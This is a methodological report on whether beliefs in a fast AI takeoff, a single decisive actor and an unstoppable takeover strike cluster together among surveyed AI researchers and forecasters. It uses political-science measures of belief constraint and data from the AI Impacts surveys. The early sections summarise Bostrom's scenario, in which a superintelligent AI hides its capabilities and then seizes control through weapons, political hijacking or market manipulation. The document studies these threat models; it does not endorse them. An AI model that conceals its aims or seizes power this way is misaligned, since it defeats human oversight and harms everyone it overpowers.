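# Do beliefs about a fast AI takeover cluster together? Evidence from surveys, forecasting tournaments and report reviews

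## The three beliefs and who has been asked about them

One account of how artificial intelligence (AI) could end in catastrophe combines three beliefs. The first is that AI will improve explosively once it reaches roughly human level. The second is that one AI system, company or state will pull so far ahead that no other can check it. The third is that the rest of the world will be unable to stop that actor when it tries to take control. The best-known version of this account is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. If someone holds the first belief, can we predict what they think about the other two? The answer does not depend on whether the beliefs are true.

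### Fast takeoff

In this report, a fast takeoff is a transition from roughly human-level AI to vastly superhuman AI in months or a few years. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on Bostrom's book, describes his categories in *Superintelligence 6*: a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one takes months or years, and a slow one takes decades or centuries. Most of what this report calls fast is therefore "moderate" for Bostrom. A person who dismisses the idea of a takeoff within a weekend may think one over eighteen months is quite likely.

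Takeoff speed is easy to confuse with timelines, which are about when human-level AI will arrive. Someone can think human-level AI is a century away and still expect superintelligence to follow soon after. The reverse combination may be common today. Ajeya Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, suspects that many people who worry little about AI expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that roughly matches people across the board) very soon but expect it to change the physical world very slowly. Cotra also sees some connection between timelines and speed, because forecasters with the very shortest timelines tend to have a milder kind of AGI in mind, which leaves more time between AGI and superintelligence. An answer about timelines is therefore only weak evidence of someone's views on takeoff speed.

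Answers about takeoff speed also depend on the starting point. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) used "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The definition covers what is feasible, even if no one adopts it, and excludes tasks such as jury service where being human matters in itself. Machines that beat people at *every* task would already be well above human level at many of them, so part of the takeoff could be over before HLMI arrives.

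The end point of takeoff is also unsettled. Cotra would measure takeoff by how many years of progress, at the old human pace, physical technologies like batteries and robotics make in one calendar year. Even the "slow" takeoff in Cotra's post leads from automated science to an unrecognisable world within years, so it could count as fast under the definition above.

Someone could hold this belief without the other two if they expected a dozen laboratories to go through the takeoff at the same time, each strong enough to restrain the others.

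### A single decisive actor

A single decisive actor is one AI system, company or state that gets so far ahead that no other can restrain it. Writers also call this a unipolar outcome. Predicting such an outcome is a much stronger claim than predicting that one or two companies will dominate the AI market, since a company with nearly all the sales in its industry still answers to courts, tax collectors and ultimately armies. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made this point in the discussion below Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014). He thought it more likely that others would seize a dominant firm's assets by force than that the firm would start taking the world's resources without serious repercussions.

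Very capable AI also does not by itself produce a single dominant actor. Katja Grace pointed out that the copies of one AI program might together outperform all of humanity without giving anyone a decisive lead, because different owners would use them for different ends, as has happened with most technologies.

Bostrom's word "singleton" causes some confusion here. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A dictatorship would qualify, but so would a democratic world republic, or even a moral code that everyone adopts and enforces. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, and someone can agree with him without expecting any AI project to outrun the rest.

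Someone could believe in a single decisive actor without holding the other two beliefs. For example, they might expect governments to hand all advanced AI to one international authority over several decades. No single state could challenge this authority, but its members could still dismantle it by acting together.

### An unstoppable strike

An unstoppable strike is a bid for control that the rest of the world, even acting together, cannot prevent, resist or reverse. In Bostrom's scenario, a superintelligent AI prepares in secret and reveals itself only when it no longer needs secrecy. Bostrom suggests it could use weapons, hijack political processes or manipulate financial markets.

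Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage" means a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. It overlaps with both this belief and the belief in a single actor, because whoever has such a lead is far ahead and could, by definition, carry out the strike. A respondent who gives a probability for decisive strategic advantage is therefore answering about both, but not about whether the holder would use the advantage.

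People can also think AI is very dangerous without believing in a strike. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) describes five routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparable and permanent loss. Only one involves a single hostile system that quickly becomes capable of world domination. In another, many AI systems seek influence and humans permanently lose theirs. In a third, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones people care about, and humans gradually lose influence. The other two are deliberate misuse of AI and a war that AI makes worse. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% may have any of these in mind. Someone else may be sure that a superintelligence could overpower everybody, but rate the overall danger low because they expect its builders to keep it under control.

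Someone could believe in an unstoppable strike without holding the other two beliefs. For example, they might expect many AI systems, built by rival firms over decades of steady progress, to turn on their owners together and overwhelm every defence.

### Why the beliefs might go together

These combinations are coherent, but Bostrom gave reasons to expect them to be rare. His argument starts from past technology races, in which the leader was typically a few months to a few years ahead. The Soviet Union, for instance, tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States. With leads of that size, the first project would finish a takeoff lasting days or weeks before the next project began, while a takeoff lasting decades would have several projects under way at the same time.

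For anything in between, the outcome depends on how the pace of progress changes during the takeoff. Bostrom expects progress to speed up at the "crossover", the point after which the AI does most of the work of improving itself. Suppose the takeoff lasts a year, with nine months before the crossover and three after it, and the leader starts six months before its nearest rival. The leader reaches superintelligence in month 12, three months before the rival reaches its own crossover in month 15. A six-month lead therefore produces an enormous gap in ability, even though both projects follow the same curve.

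In Bostrom's argument, a superintelligence with a lead would outclass everyone at strategy, hacking, persuasion and weapons research, and could disable rival projects before they caught up. He also thinks an AI would be more likely than a government to take that chance. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years and did not use them to impose a world government. Cost, caution and the fear that insiders will turn on one another hold human groups back, but they need not restrain a single machine agent.

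Cotra argues more briefly that if a six-month lead in AI becomes a lead of centuries in weapons technology, the country in front can probably impose its will on everyone else. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, find this whole chain of reasoning in recent writing on national security and call it the "dominance doctrine". On this view, AI automates AI research, any gap between competitors widens, and the leader gains the means to neutralise its opponents easily.

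Christiano doubts that a small lead would become a decisive one. He argues that new technologies usually spread, and that the rest of the world will still outpace a small group with a better method unless the method makes up for the difference in size. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else. A reader objected that this estimate was too high, since a project might need only a well-chosen part of the world's resources, such as its armies. Christiano replied that a 1,000-fold jump would still leave the project smaller than the world's militaries.

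Christiano agrees with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability, especially unexpected ones, could well produce a decisive advantage, but he doubts that the changes will be so fast. Katja Grace noticed more generally that few people believe one AI project will dictate the future, often because they have already rejected a fast takeoff. If doubters usually reason like this, the two beliefs should go together among sceptics as well as believers.

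Other authors suggest a weaker connection. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues from historical analogies that one project could win even if progress is gradual. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) makes a case for serious danger that requires neither a sudden takeoff nor a single dominant actor. Taken together, these arguments suggest that most people who expect a fast takeoff should also expect a single winner, while people who expect a slow takeoff may or may not.

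### Why the link matters

Anyone who wants a probability for the whole account has to combine its parts. Write F for a fast takeoff, S for a single decisive actor and U for an unstoppable strike, and read the upright bar as "given". Then

$P(F, S, U) = P(F) \times P(S \mid F) \times P(U \mid F, S)$

Suppose a forecaster gives each of the three beliefs a 30% chance of being true. If the beliefs are unrelated, the chance that all three are true is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. If the forecaster instead thinks that a fast takeoff would make a single actor 80% likely, and that the two together would make an unstoppable strike 80% likely, the chance of all three is 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 19%. That is about seven times as high, even though the chance of each belief on its own can still be 30%.

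Survey averages can mislead in a similar way, even when every respondent treats the three beliefs as independent. Suppose one person gives 90% to each belief and another gives 10%. The average for each belief is 50%, and multiplying the three averages gives 12.5%. But multiplying each person's own answers first gives about 73% for one and 0.1% for the other, which average to 36.5%. If both people had answered 50% throughout, the published averages would be the same, and 12.5% would be right. To distinguish these cases, we need to know whether the same people gave the high answers for all three beliefs.

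### The respondents and the sources

The largest set of answers comes from researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data. In the autumn of 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published peer-reviewed work in the previous year at one of six leading venues. It was the third such survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, after rounds in 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues caution that the respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. To keep the questionnaire short, the team put most questions to random subsets of the sample, and 1,714 people gave usable answers on the date of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Two results from the same survey can therefore come from different people, which makes it harder to tell whether people who hold one belief also hold another.

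AI safety and governance researchers study how to keep advanced AI under control and how institutions should handle it. There are far fewer of them than machine-learning authors, and many have spent years on the scenarios at issue. In August 2020 Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wrote to 135 of them, at organisations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and 75 replied. Respondents were to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, a condition that a general sample of machine-learning authors could hardly meet. But people seldom take up AI safety as a career unless they already find some such scenario plausible.

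Superforecasters are people who performed among the best in earlier forecasting tournaments, and they are usually not AI specialists. A tournament differs from a survey mainly in how much time and argument go into each answer. Participants give probabilities, read one another's reasons and can revise their answers, whereas survey respondents typically answer once and alone. Organisers can also invite AI specialists, so that they and the superforecasters answer identically worded questions.

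The published reviews of Carlsmith's report are the smallest but most detailed source. Carlsmith wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, and split the case for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. The first is that it will be feasible to build powerful AI systems that make plans, and the last is that humanity will be permanently disempowered. He gave each premise a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true. Invited reviewers gave their own probabilities for the same premises and explained each one in writing. There are too few reviewers for reliable statistics.

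## What it means for beliefs to cluster

"These beliefs cluster" can mean that people who rate one belief as likely tend to rate the others as likely. It can also mean that surprisingly many people hold all three, that each person treats one belief as a reason to accept another, or that respondents fall into separate camps. Some of these claims can be true while others are false, so each needs its own measure.

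### Constraint in political beliefs

The question comes from political science. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, defined a belief system as a set of ideas and attitudes with some connection between them, which he called "constraint". Static constraint is how well we can predict a person's other views from one we know. In 1964, for example, an American who opposed expanding Social Security probably opposed federal aid to education as well. Dynamic constraint is how likely a person who changes one view is to adjust their other views to fit.

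Converse's best-known figures are for static constraint. He compared how candidates for Congress and a sample of the national electorate answered questions in 1958 on seven issues, including public employment, school funding and foreign aid. The average association between answers on pairs of domestic issues was 0.53 among the candidates and 0.23 among the public, where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one.

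Converse thought that logic explained little of why beliefs cluster. In his account, a few people combine ideas into a system, and the ideas then spread in "packages". Many people learn which ideas go together without learning why. The combinations can also change. The American temperance movement seemed a natural ally of small-town Republicans in the 1960s, but eighty years earlier it had important allies on the urban left.

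The beliefs in Bostrom's scenario could also spread together. One reader of *Superintelligence* might accept all three because the argument from each to the next is convincing, and another because the book presents them as a single story. Both readers would give the same pattern of answers in a survey.

Thinking about a subject can also strengthen the connections between beliefs about it. Converse describes an experiment in which the psychologist William McGuire scattered the parts of a few syllogisms through a long questionnaire for students. When the students answered it again a week later, their answers were more consistent, although nobody had pointed out the connections. We might therefore expect more static constraint among AI safety researchers, who think about takeover scenarios professionally, than among machine-learning authors who are asked about them in a survey.

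### Correlation across people

Between-person correlation is the modern form of static constraint. Suppose 100 respondents answer yes or no to each of the three beliefs, and 30 say yes to each. If the answers are unrelated, we should expect 9 people to hold any given pair of beliefs and 2.7 to hold all three. If instead 18 people hold each pair and 15 hold all three, the beliefs cluster.

| Beliefs held | Expected if unrelated | Clustered example |
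|---|---|---|
| All three | 2.7 | 15 |
| Exactly two | 18.9 | 9 |
| Exactly one | 44.1 | 27 |
| None | 34.3 | 49 |

For yes-or-no answers, the usual measure is the phi coefficient. Write $p_F$ and $p_S$ for the shares of respondents who expect a fast takeoff and a single decisive actor, and $p_{FS}$ for the share who expect both. Then

$\phi = \dfrac{p_{FS} - p_F\,p_S}{\sqrt{p_F(1-p_F)\,p_S(1-p_S)}} = \dfrac{0.18 - 0.09}{0.21} = 0.43$

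Phi is 0 when the answers are unrelated and 1 when the same people say yes to both. In this example, 18 of the 30 people who expect a fast takeoff also expect a single actor (60%), compared with 12 of the other 70 (17%).

When respondents give probabilities, the equivalent measure is Pearson's correlation coefficient, which is higher when the answers lie closer to a rising straight line. A few people who answer 95% to everything can greatly affect it if most others answer below 5%. Rank correlation reduces this problem by using only the order of the answers.

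Phi can understate the link between expecting a fast takeoff and expecting a single actor, because the first belief may predict the second better than the second predicts the first. Suppose that, out of 100 people, 30 expect a fast takeoff and 60 expect a single actor, including all 30 who expect a fast takeoff. The first belief then predicts the second perfectly, but phi is only 0.53, because it can reach 1 only when both beliefs have the same number of holders. Converse noted that correlation and this kind of one-way ordering are different types of constraint. The percentages in each direction, here 100% and 50%, are therefore useful alongside phi.

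The correlation across people also affects how much evidence a survey provides. If three questions each had a result of 30% and every phi were 1, the same 30 people would account for all three results, and two of the questions would add nothing. With phi at 0.43, three answers from one person provide about as much evidence as 1.6 unrelated answers, since 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.43) = 1.6. The 300 answers in the survey of 100 people are then equivalent to about 160 independent answers as a measure of how widely people accept the general picture.

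A high correlation may also mean that respondents took their views from the same source, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence for those views. But people who concluded independently that a fast takeoff would leave a single actor in control would produce the same correlation.

### How many people hold all three

The correlations between pairs of beliefs do not determine how many people hold all three. If 30 out of 100 people hold each belief and 18 hold each pair, the correlation (phi) for every pair is 0.43, but the number who hold all three can be anything from 6 to 18. When 6 people hold all three, another 36 hold exactly two and nobody holds exactly one, whereas nobody holds exactly two when 18 people hold all three.

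More people than expected can hold all three beliefs even when every phi is zero. Suppose that, out of 100 people, 9 hold all three beliefs, 63 hold exactly one (21 for each belief) and 28 hold none. Each pair of beliefs then has 9 holders, as it would if the beliefs were unrelated, but more than three times as many people as expected hold all three.

We can measure clustering directly by dividing the observed number of people with all three beliefs by the number expected if the beliefs were unrelated. In the table above this is 15 / 2.7, or about 5.6. To test whether the whole pattern could be due to chance, we can use Pearson's chi-squared statistic. For each of the eight possible combinations of answers, we square the difference between the observed and expected counts and divide by the expected count. The results add up to 74, of which 56 comes from the 15 people with all three beliefs.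 If the beliefs were unrelated, the total would exceed 9.5 only about one time in twenty.

A count like this depends on what counts as holding a belief, and it is not a probability for the scenario. A respondent might think each of the three beliefs is 60% likely to be true and treat them as independent. A researcher who counts anything above 50% as a yes would record this person as holding all three, but the person's probability that all three are true is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%.

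### Dependence within one person

Suppose forecaster X gives a 20% chance to a fast takeoff and a 20% chance to a single decisive actor, while forecaster Y gives 80% to each. Both think the two events are unrelated, so learning that a fast takeoff had happened would not change either forecaster's estimate for a single actor. The correlation across these two people is 1, even though the dependence within each person is zero. Y may simply be more inclined than X to expect dramatic events.

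Averaging their answers creates a dependence that neither of them believes in. X gives both events together a 4% chance and Y gives them 64%, for an average of 34%. Their average for a fast takeoff is 50%, so the averaged figures imply that a single actor is 68% likely given a fast takeoff (0.34 / 0.50), compared with 50% overall. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) notes that when every individual treats two events as independent, averaging their probabilities usually makes the events dependent.

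The reverse can happen too. Each of these four forecasters thinks that a fast takeoff would double the chance of a single actor.

| Forecaster | Fast takeoff | Single actor | Single actor, given a fast takeoff | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20% | 40% | 8% |
| B | 20% | 40% | 80% | 16% |
| C | 40% | 20% | 40% | 16% |
| D | 40% | 40% | 80% | 32% |

Across the four people, the correlation between the first two columns is zero, so a researcher who saw only those columns would find no connection between the beliefs and would underestimate everyone's probability for the combination by half.

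If everyone gives identical answers, there is no variation to correlate, even when all of them are convinced that a fast takeoff would almost guarantee a single winner.

The probability of the whole account depends on how each person thinks the events are related. The terms $P(S \mid F)$ and $P(U \mid F, S)$ are one forecaster's judgements about how events would affect one another, and a correlation across respondents cannot replace them.

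We can also use these terms to describe how a consistent forecaster should respond to news, which is what Converse meant by dynamic constraint. Suppose a forecaster gives 30% to a fast takeoff, 30% to a single actor, and 80% to a single actor if there is a fast takeoff. To be consistent, they must give about 9% to a single actor if there is *no* fast takeoff. If new evidence raises their chance of a fast takeoff to 50% and leaves the 80% and 9% unchanged, their chance of a single actor should rise to 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.09, or about 44%. Forecaster X, who sees no connection between the two, would not change their estimate of a single actor.

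In *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, political scientists Coppock and Green (2020) tested whether people's views move together in this way. They recruited 2,181 congressional staff, journalists and other political and financial professionals, and randomly assigned most of them to read one of four libertarian opinion pieces, on rail funding, a flat tax, veterans' healthcare or Wall Street. Attitudes on different issues had an average correlation of 0.22 across this group. Reading a piece moved attitudes on its subject by an average of 0.22 standard deviations, but attitudes on the other subjects by only 0.01.

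Coppock and Green see this as evidence that people can hold views that go together without changing one when another changes. They suggest that politically active people may face criticism for inconsistency, which could keep their views aligned even if those views aren't connected in their minds.

But the experiment doesn't rule out spillover among the professionals. If attitudes had moved in proportion to their correlation, the effect on other subjects would have been about 22% of the direct effect, which is within the professionals' 95% confidence interval of about −26% to 26%.

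Other experiments did find spillover. Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt (2022), in *Belief system networks can be used to predict where to expect dynamic constraint*, report two studies, each with about 3,000 Americans, that changed attitudes to terrorism, crime or banking. Other attitudes changed as well, and those more closely linked to the targeted attitude typically changed more.

*Between-person methods provide limited insight about within-person belief systems* (Brandt and Morgan, 2021) makes the most direct comparison, using surveys that followed Dutch and American respondents for between six months and ten years. Correlations across people were larger than correlations between changes in the same person's views, and the two sometimes had opposite signs. Two views can drift together for unrelated reasons, so changes over time don't measure conditional probabilities. Even so, the result is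 a reason for caution when inferring how one person thinks from a correlation across many people.

The three beliefs about AI may well depend on one another more than these political attitudes do. A view on rail funding gives people little reason to change their minds about veterans' hospitals, whereas Bostrom offers a causal argument from a fast takeoff to a single winner. Dependence within a person should also be easier to measure for forecasts. *Mapping Individual Level Belief Systems* (Cassario and Brandt, 2024) relied on an exercise called the conceptual similarity task to map individuals' political beliefs, and found denser connections between beliefs in people who knew more about politics. A forecaster can state $P(S \mid F)$ directly, and some forecasting studies have asked for probabilities of this kind.

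### Camps or a sliding scale

Beliefs can be strongly correlated across people whether or not those people form distinct groups. One camp might accept Bostrom's scenario while another rejects it, or people might differ only in their general level of concern about AI, which makes them more or less likely to accept each belief.

Statisticians represent camps with a latent class model, which divides people into groups that nobody observes directly (hence "latent"). In this model, answers are unrelated within each group and correlate overall only because the groups are mixed together. Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Class Analysis*, apply such models to tests for schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease. The two groups are infected and uninfected people, and in the simplest version of the model, different tests tend to agree only because they detect the same infection. The alternative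 is a single-factor model, which replaces the groups with one continuous quantity, such as a person's general level of concern.

Both models can produce almost the same data. Suppose 19% of respondents belong to a camp whose members have a 91% chance of holding each belief, while the other 81% have a 15% chance. The expected counts then match the clustered column of the first table, apart from rounding.

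A smooth scale can produce almost the same numbers as the camps. On this scale, each person has their own chance of holding any one of the beliefs. These chances range continuously from 0 to 1, with most people near the bottom (a beta distribution with a mean and standard deviation of 0.3). On average, 30 people still hold each belief, 18 hold each pair, and phi is still 0.43. The only visible difference is that about 13 people hold all three beliefs instead of 15, and in a sample of 100 that number would often vary by three or four through chance alone.

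A more basic problem is that three yes-or-no questions are too few to test whether respondents fall into two camps. *Latent class modeling to compare testing platforms for detection of antibodies* gives the standard rule that a model's degrees of freedom equal the number of possible answer patterns, minus the number of quantities the model must estimate, minus one. Three questions have eight answer patterns, and a two-camp model must estimate seven quantities: the size of one camp and, for each camp, the chance of a yes to each question. That leaves zero degrees of freedom, so the model's fit can't be tested, and a good fit is no evidence that the camps exist.

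Asking more questions helps, but perhaps not enough. Koukounari and colleagues discuss two ways to extend the simple two-group model, and report that the two are typically very hard to tell apart with ten or fewer tests. One adds a continuous difference between individuals, and the other adds people whose results are certain to be all positive or all negative.

Asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers gives researchers more detail, but they need to look beyond the correlations. *On the relation between the linear factor model and the latent profile model* (2011) points out that models with groups and models with a continuous scale imply equivalent breakdowns of the covariances, from which correlations are calculated. The full spread of answers can reveal more, because two well-separated groups should leave few people in the middle, while a continuous scale need not leave such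 a gap.

Answers can fit a single scale well even when respondents fall into separate camps. *A valid and reliable measure of nothing* describes simulated answers to ten questions from 200 respondents in four groups with no natural order. A single-factor model fitted the data perfectly.

Whether AI researchers form distinct camps or differ only by degree affects what it means to say that some percentage of them "believe in" the fast takeover scenario. If they form camps, we can try to estimate how many belong to each. Otherwise, the percentage depends on where the person analysing the survey draws the line. Psychiatry has a similar problem with diagnoses. *Dimensional Latent Structure of Callous-Unemotional Traits in German Adolescents* explains that if a trait is continuous, any cut-off between groups has to come from criteria outside the trait.

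## Takeoff speed in the large surveys of AI researchers

Several surveys have asked the same AI researchers about both takeoff speed and catastrophe. Their published questions do not cover a single decisive actor, so at best they can show whether people who expect a fast takeoff also expect a bad outcome.

### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Müller and Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to about 550 people in four groups in 2012 and 2013, and reported the 170 responses in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that matches a typical human at most professions, a less demanding definition than AI Impacts later used.

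Assuming that HLMI would exist at some point, respondents estimated the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of HLMI, and within thirty. The median was 10% and the mean 19% for two years, compared with a median of 75% and a mean of 62% for thirty. On the same web page, respondents divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

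| Group | Responses | Superintelligence within 2 years (median) | Existential catastrophe (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 15% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 5% | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 5% | 8% |

The groups that gave more weight to a fast takeoff also gave more weight to catastrophe. Across the four rows, the correlation between the last two columns is 0.98.

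The group averages in the table don't show whether individuals who expect a fast takeoff also expect a catastrophe. Inferring a correlation among individuals from one among group averages is called the ecological fallacy. Suppose that half the members of every group gave a takeoff figure 5 points above their group's figure in the table and a catastrophe figure 6 points below it, while the other half did the reverse. In the Greek association, for example, half would give 10% for a fast takeoff and 0% for a catastrophe, and the other half would give 0% and 12%. The table would stay the same, but within each group, the people who thought a fast takeoff more likely would be less worried about a catastrophe. If the groups were equally large, the correlation across all individuals would be exactly zero.

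The group averages could be correlated because of how the groups were formed. One of the conferences on artificial general intelligence was about its impacts and risks, so it probably attracted people who already took both a fast takeoff and a catastrophe seriously. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences from which they drew the first two groups, and they told everyone they contacted that the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence. People who disliked the subject may have been less likely to reply, especially in the Greek association, where only one member in ten replied.

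Individual answers would avoid the fallacy. Each respondent answered both questions, so anyone with Müller and Bostrom's original data could calculate the correlation directly.

### Three questions about an intelligence explosion

The AI Impacts surveys are much larger, with 738 respondents in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The 2016 and 2022 waves covered only two of the six venues in the 2023 survey. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the wording of its three questions about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up its own improvement:

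- Assuming that HLMI will exist, how likely is global technological improvement to "dramatically increase (e.g. by a factor of ten)" because of machine intelligence within two years of HLMI? And within thirty?
- On the same assumption, how likely is machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions", meaning vastly more capable or vastly cheaper, within two years? And within thirty?
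- Some people argue that once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. How likely is this argument to be "broadly correct"?

Grace and colleagues found almost no change in the median answers over seven years. The numbers of answers are in brackets.

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
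| Explosive progress within 2 years of HLMI | 20% (225) | 20% (339) | 20% (298) |
| Explosive progress within 30 years | 80% (225) | 80% (339) | 80% (297) |
| AI vastly better than humans within 2 years | 10% (213) | 10% (371) | 10% (281) |
| AI vastly better than humans within 30 years | 50% (214) | 60% (371) | 60% (282) |
| Argument broadly correct | 41–60% (232) | 41–60% (386) | 41–60% (299) |

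The question about vastly better AI within two years comes closest to the earlier definition of a fast takeoff, but it doesn't require AI to be vastly superhuman. AI with only human ability would count as "vastly better" if it did the work for a hundredth of the price.

The third question is the easiest to agree with, because respondents can think the feedback loop could work as described without expecting it to happen, and because the time frame is five years instead of two. In 2023, 29% of respondents called the argument likely or quite likely to be correct, 24% gave it about even odds, and 47% called it unlikely or quite unlikely. Estimates of how many AI researchers believe in a fast takeoff would therefore be quite different depending on the question used.

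Between 2022 and 2023, the takeoff medians hardly changed, although the date by which respondents collectively gave HLMI a 50% chance moved from 2060 to 2047. This is weak evidence that takeoff speed and timelines are separate beliefs, because the two waves had different respondents and a median can stay the same even if many individuals change their views.

These answers show only what researchers thought in October 2023. AI Impacts ran another wave in 2024 but had not released the results when Katja Grace, who led all the waves, described it in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods.

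### What the same people said about catastrophe

In 2023, about a third of respondents (879 people) answered one of three questions about an intelligence explosion. Nearly everyone answered a question about the long-run impact of HLMI, with five outcomes ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Nearly everyone also answered one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

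AI Impacts assigned each question at random, independently of the others, so we can estimate how many people answered both a takeoff question and each question about catastrophe.

| Question about catastrophe (2023) | Answers | Median | Mean | Also answered a takeoff question (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run impact of HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 856 |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16% | 418 |
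| The same, caused by human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19% | 209 |
| The same, caused by AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14% | 207 |

At least 738 respondents must have answered both a takeoff question and at least one of the three extinction questions, because only 141 of the 2,778 answered none of the extinction questions.

Grace and colleagues have published the anonymised answers and the full questionnaire, so anyone can check whether respondents who expect a fast takeoff also tend to expect a catastrophe. Their paper compares the answers of different demographic groups but does not report this correlation.

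The best question to pair with takeoff speed is probably the one about long-run impact. It has the most answers, and like the two takeoff questions that ask for a percentage, it asks respondents to assume that HLMI will exist. The extinction questions don't, so someone who thought HLMI was two centuries away could expect a fast takeoff followed by catastrophe but give almost no chance of extinction within 100 years. Such answers would weaken the correlation between takeoff speed and extinction risk even though the person held both beliefs.

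The long-run impact question can also help separate fear of catastrophe from a general expectation of dramatic change, because respondents gave probabilities for both "extremely good" and "extremely bad" outcomes. Of these respondents, 64% gave both outcomes a probability above zero. If people who expect a fast takeoff give higher probabilities to both extremes, they may just expect AI to have larger effects. If they give a higher probability only to the bad extreme, that would be better evidence that they associate speed with danger.

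The 2022 data could help check whether the takeoff questions measure belief in a fast takeoff. The three questions received 1,096 answers from at most 738 people, so many respondents must have answered more than one. If people who expected explosive progress did not also tend to expect vastly better AI, at least one question would be a poor measure of that belief, and unreliable answers weaken correlations with other beliefs.

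### No question about a single actor

In the middle step of Bostrom's scenario, one AI system, company or state gets decisively ahead of the rest. Grace and colleagues report no questions about this step, so even a strong correlation between takeoff speed and catastrophe would leave it out.

Müller and Bostrom cite a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that the AI researcher Donald Michie reported in 1973. Of those who answered a question about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines, about half called the risk negligible and most of the others called it substantial.

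The nearest equivalents in the 2023 survey are two of the eleven scenarios that 1,345 respondents rated from "no concern" to "extreme concern". In one, a powerful AI system with badly set goals causes a catastrophe. In the other, AI systems with the wrong goals gain power and humans play a smaller role in decisions. About 425 of these respondents probably also answered a takeoff question. If those who expect a fast takeoff were much more concerned than other respondents about the first scenario but not the second, that would suggest that expecting a fast takeoff is linked specifically to concern about a catastrophe caused by one system.

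It still would not show that they believed in an unstoppable strike. Grace and colleagues point out that a scenario may be concerning because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both. The first scenario also does not imply that the AI system has no equals.

The extinction questions also cover many kinds of catastrophe. The one about human inability to control AI is narrower than the others, but it covers both a gradual loss of control to many systems and a sudden strike by one. Grace acknowledges in the FAQ that it is not entirely clear which extremely bad outcomes respondents have in mind, and that some mentioned outcomes other than extinction in their written comments.

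### How far the wording changes the answers

AI Impacts asks about the arrival of human-level AI in two ways. Some respondents give dates for HLMI, which covers every *task*, and others for "full automation of labour", which covers every *occupation*. An occupation is roughly a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close. In 2023, the collective forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and full automation a 50% chance by 2116. In 2022, the dates were 2060 and 2164.

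Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. In the other version, respondents first answered questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made them think about the obstacles to automation.

According to the collective forecasts, machines would outperform people in every occupation about 70 years after HLMI. But the median respondent to the takeoff question gave a 60% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within 30 years of HLMI. These figures come from different random subsets of respondents, so they do not prove that any individual was inconsistent. They do suggest that many respondents had no settled idea of what HLMI would be like. This makes the takeoff answers difficult to interpret, because the takeoff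 questions measure time from HLMI's arrival.

The form of the answer also affected the forecasts. Respondents' collective forecast for HLMI was 17 years away when they gave the year by which it would have a 50% chance of arriving, and 34 years away when they gave the probability of its arriving by a fixed year.

In both 2022 and 2023, the median answer was 10% for extinction caused by human inability to control AI and 5% for extinction from AI advances in general. These answers are inconsistent, because the first outcome is one form of the second and so can't be more likely. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) suggested two explanations. The result could be noise, because different people answered the two questions, or it could reflect the representativeness heuristic, a tendency to judge an outcome more likely when it fits a familiar story. Noise became a less convincing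 explanation in 2023, when the samples were much larger. The mean that year was 19.4% for the narrower question and 16.2% for the broader one. That difference is about 2.7 times its standard error, and one that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

If naming a cause makes a catastrophe seem more likely, respondents may give a higher probability to a question that describes a complete takeover scenario than the probabilities of its separate parts would justify.

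The first two rows of the catastrophe table show a similar oddity. The question about long-run impact is conditional on HLMI existing and covers any "extremely bad" outcome, so its answers should be at least as high as those for extinction from AI advances. But the mean was 9% for the long-run question and 16% for the extinction question. Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes in the long-run question, which may have led them to put less on each extreme.

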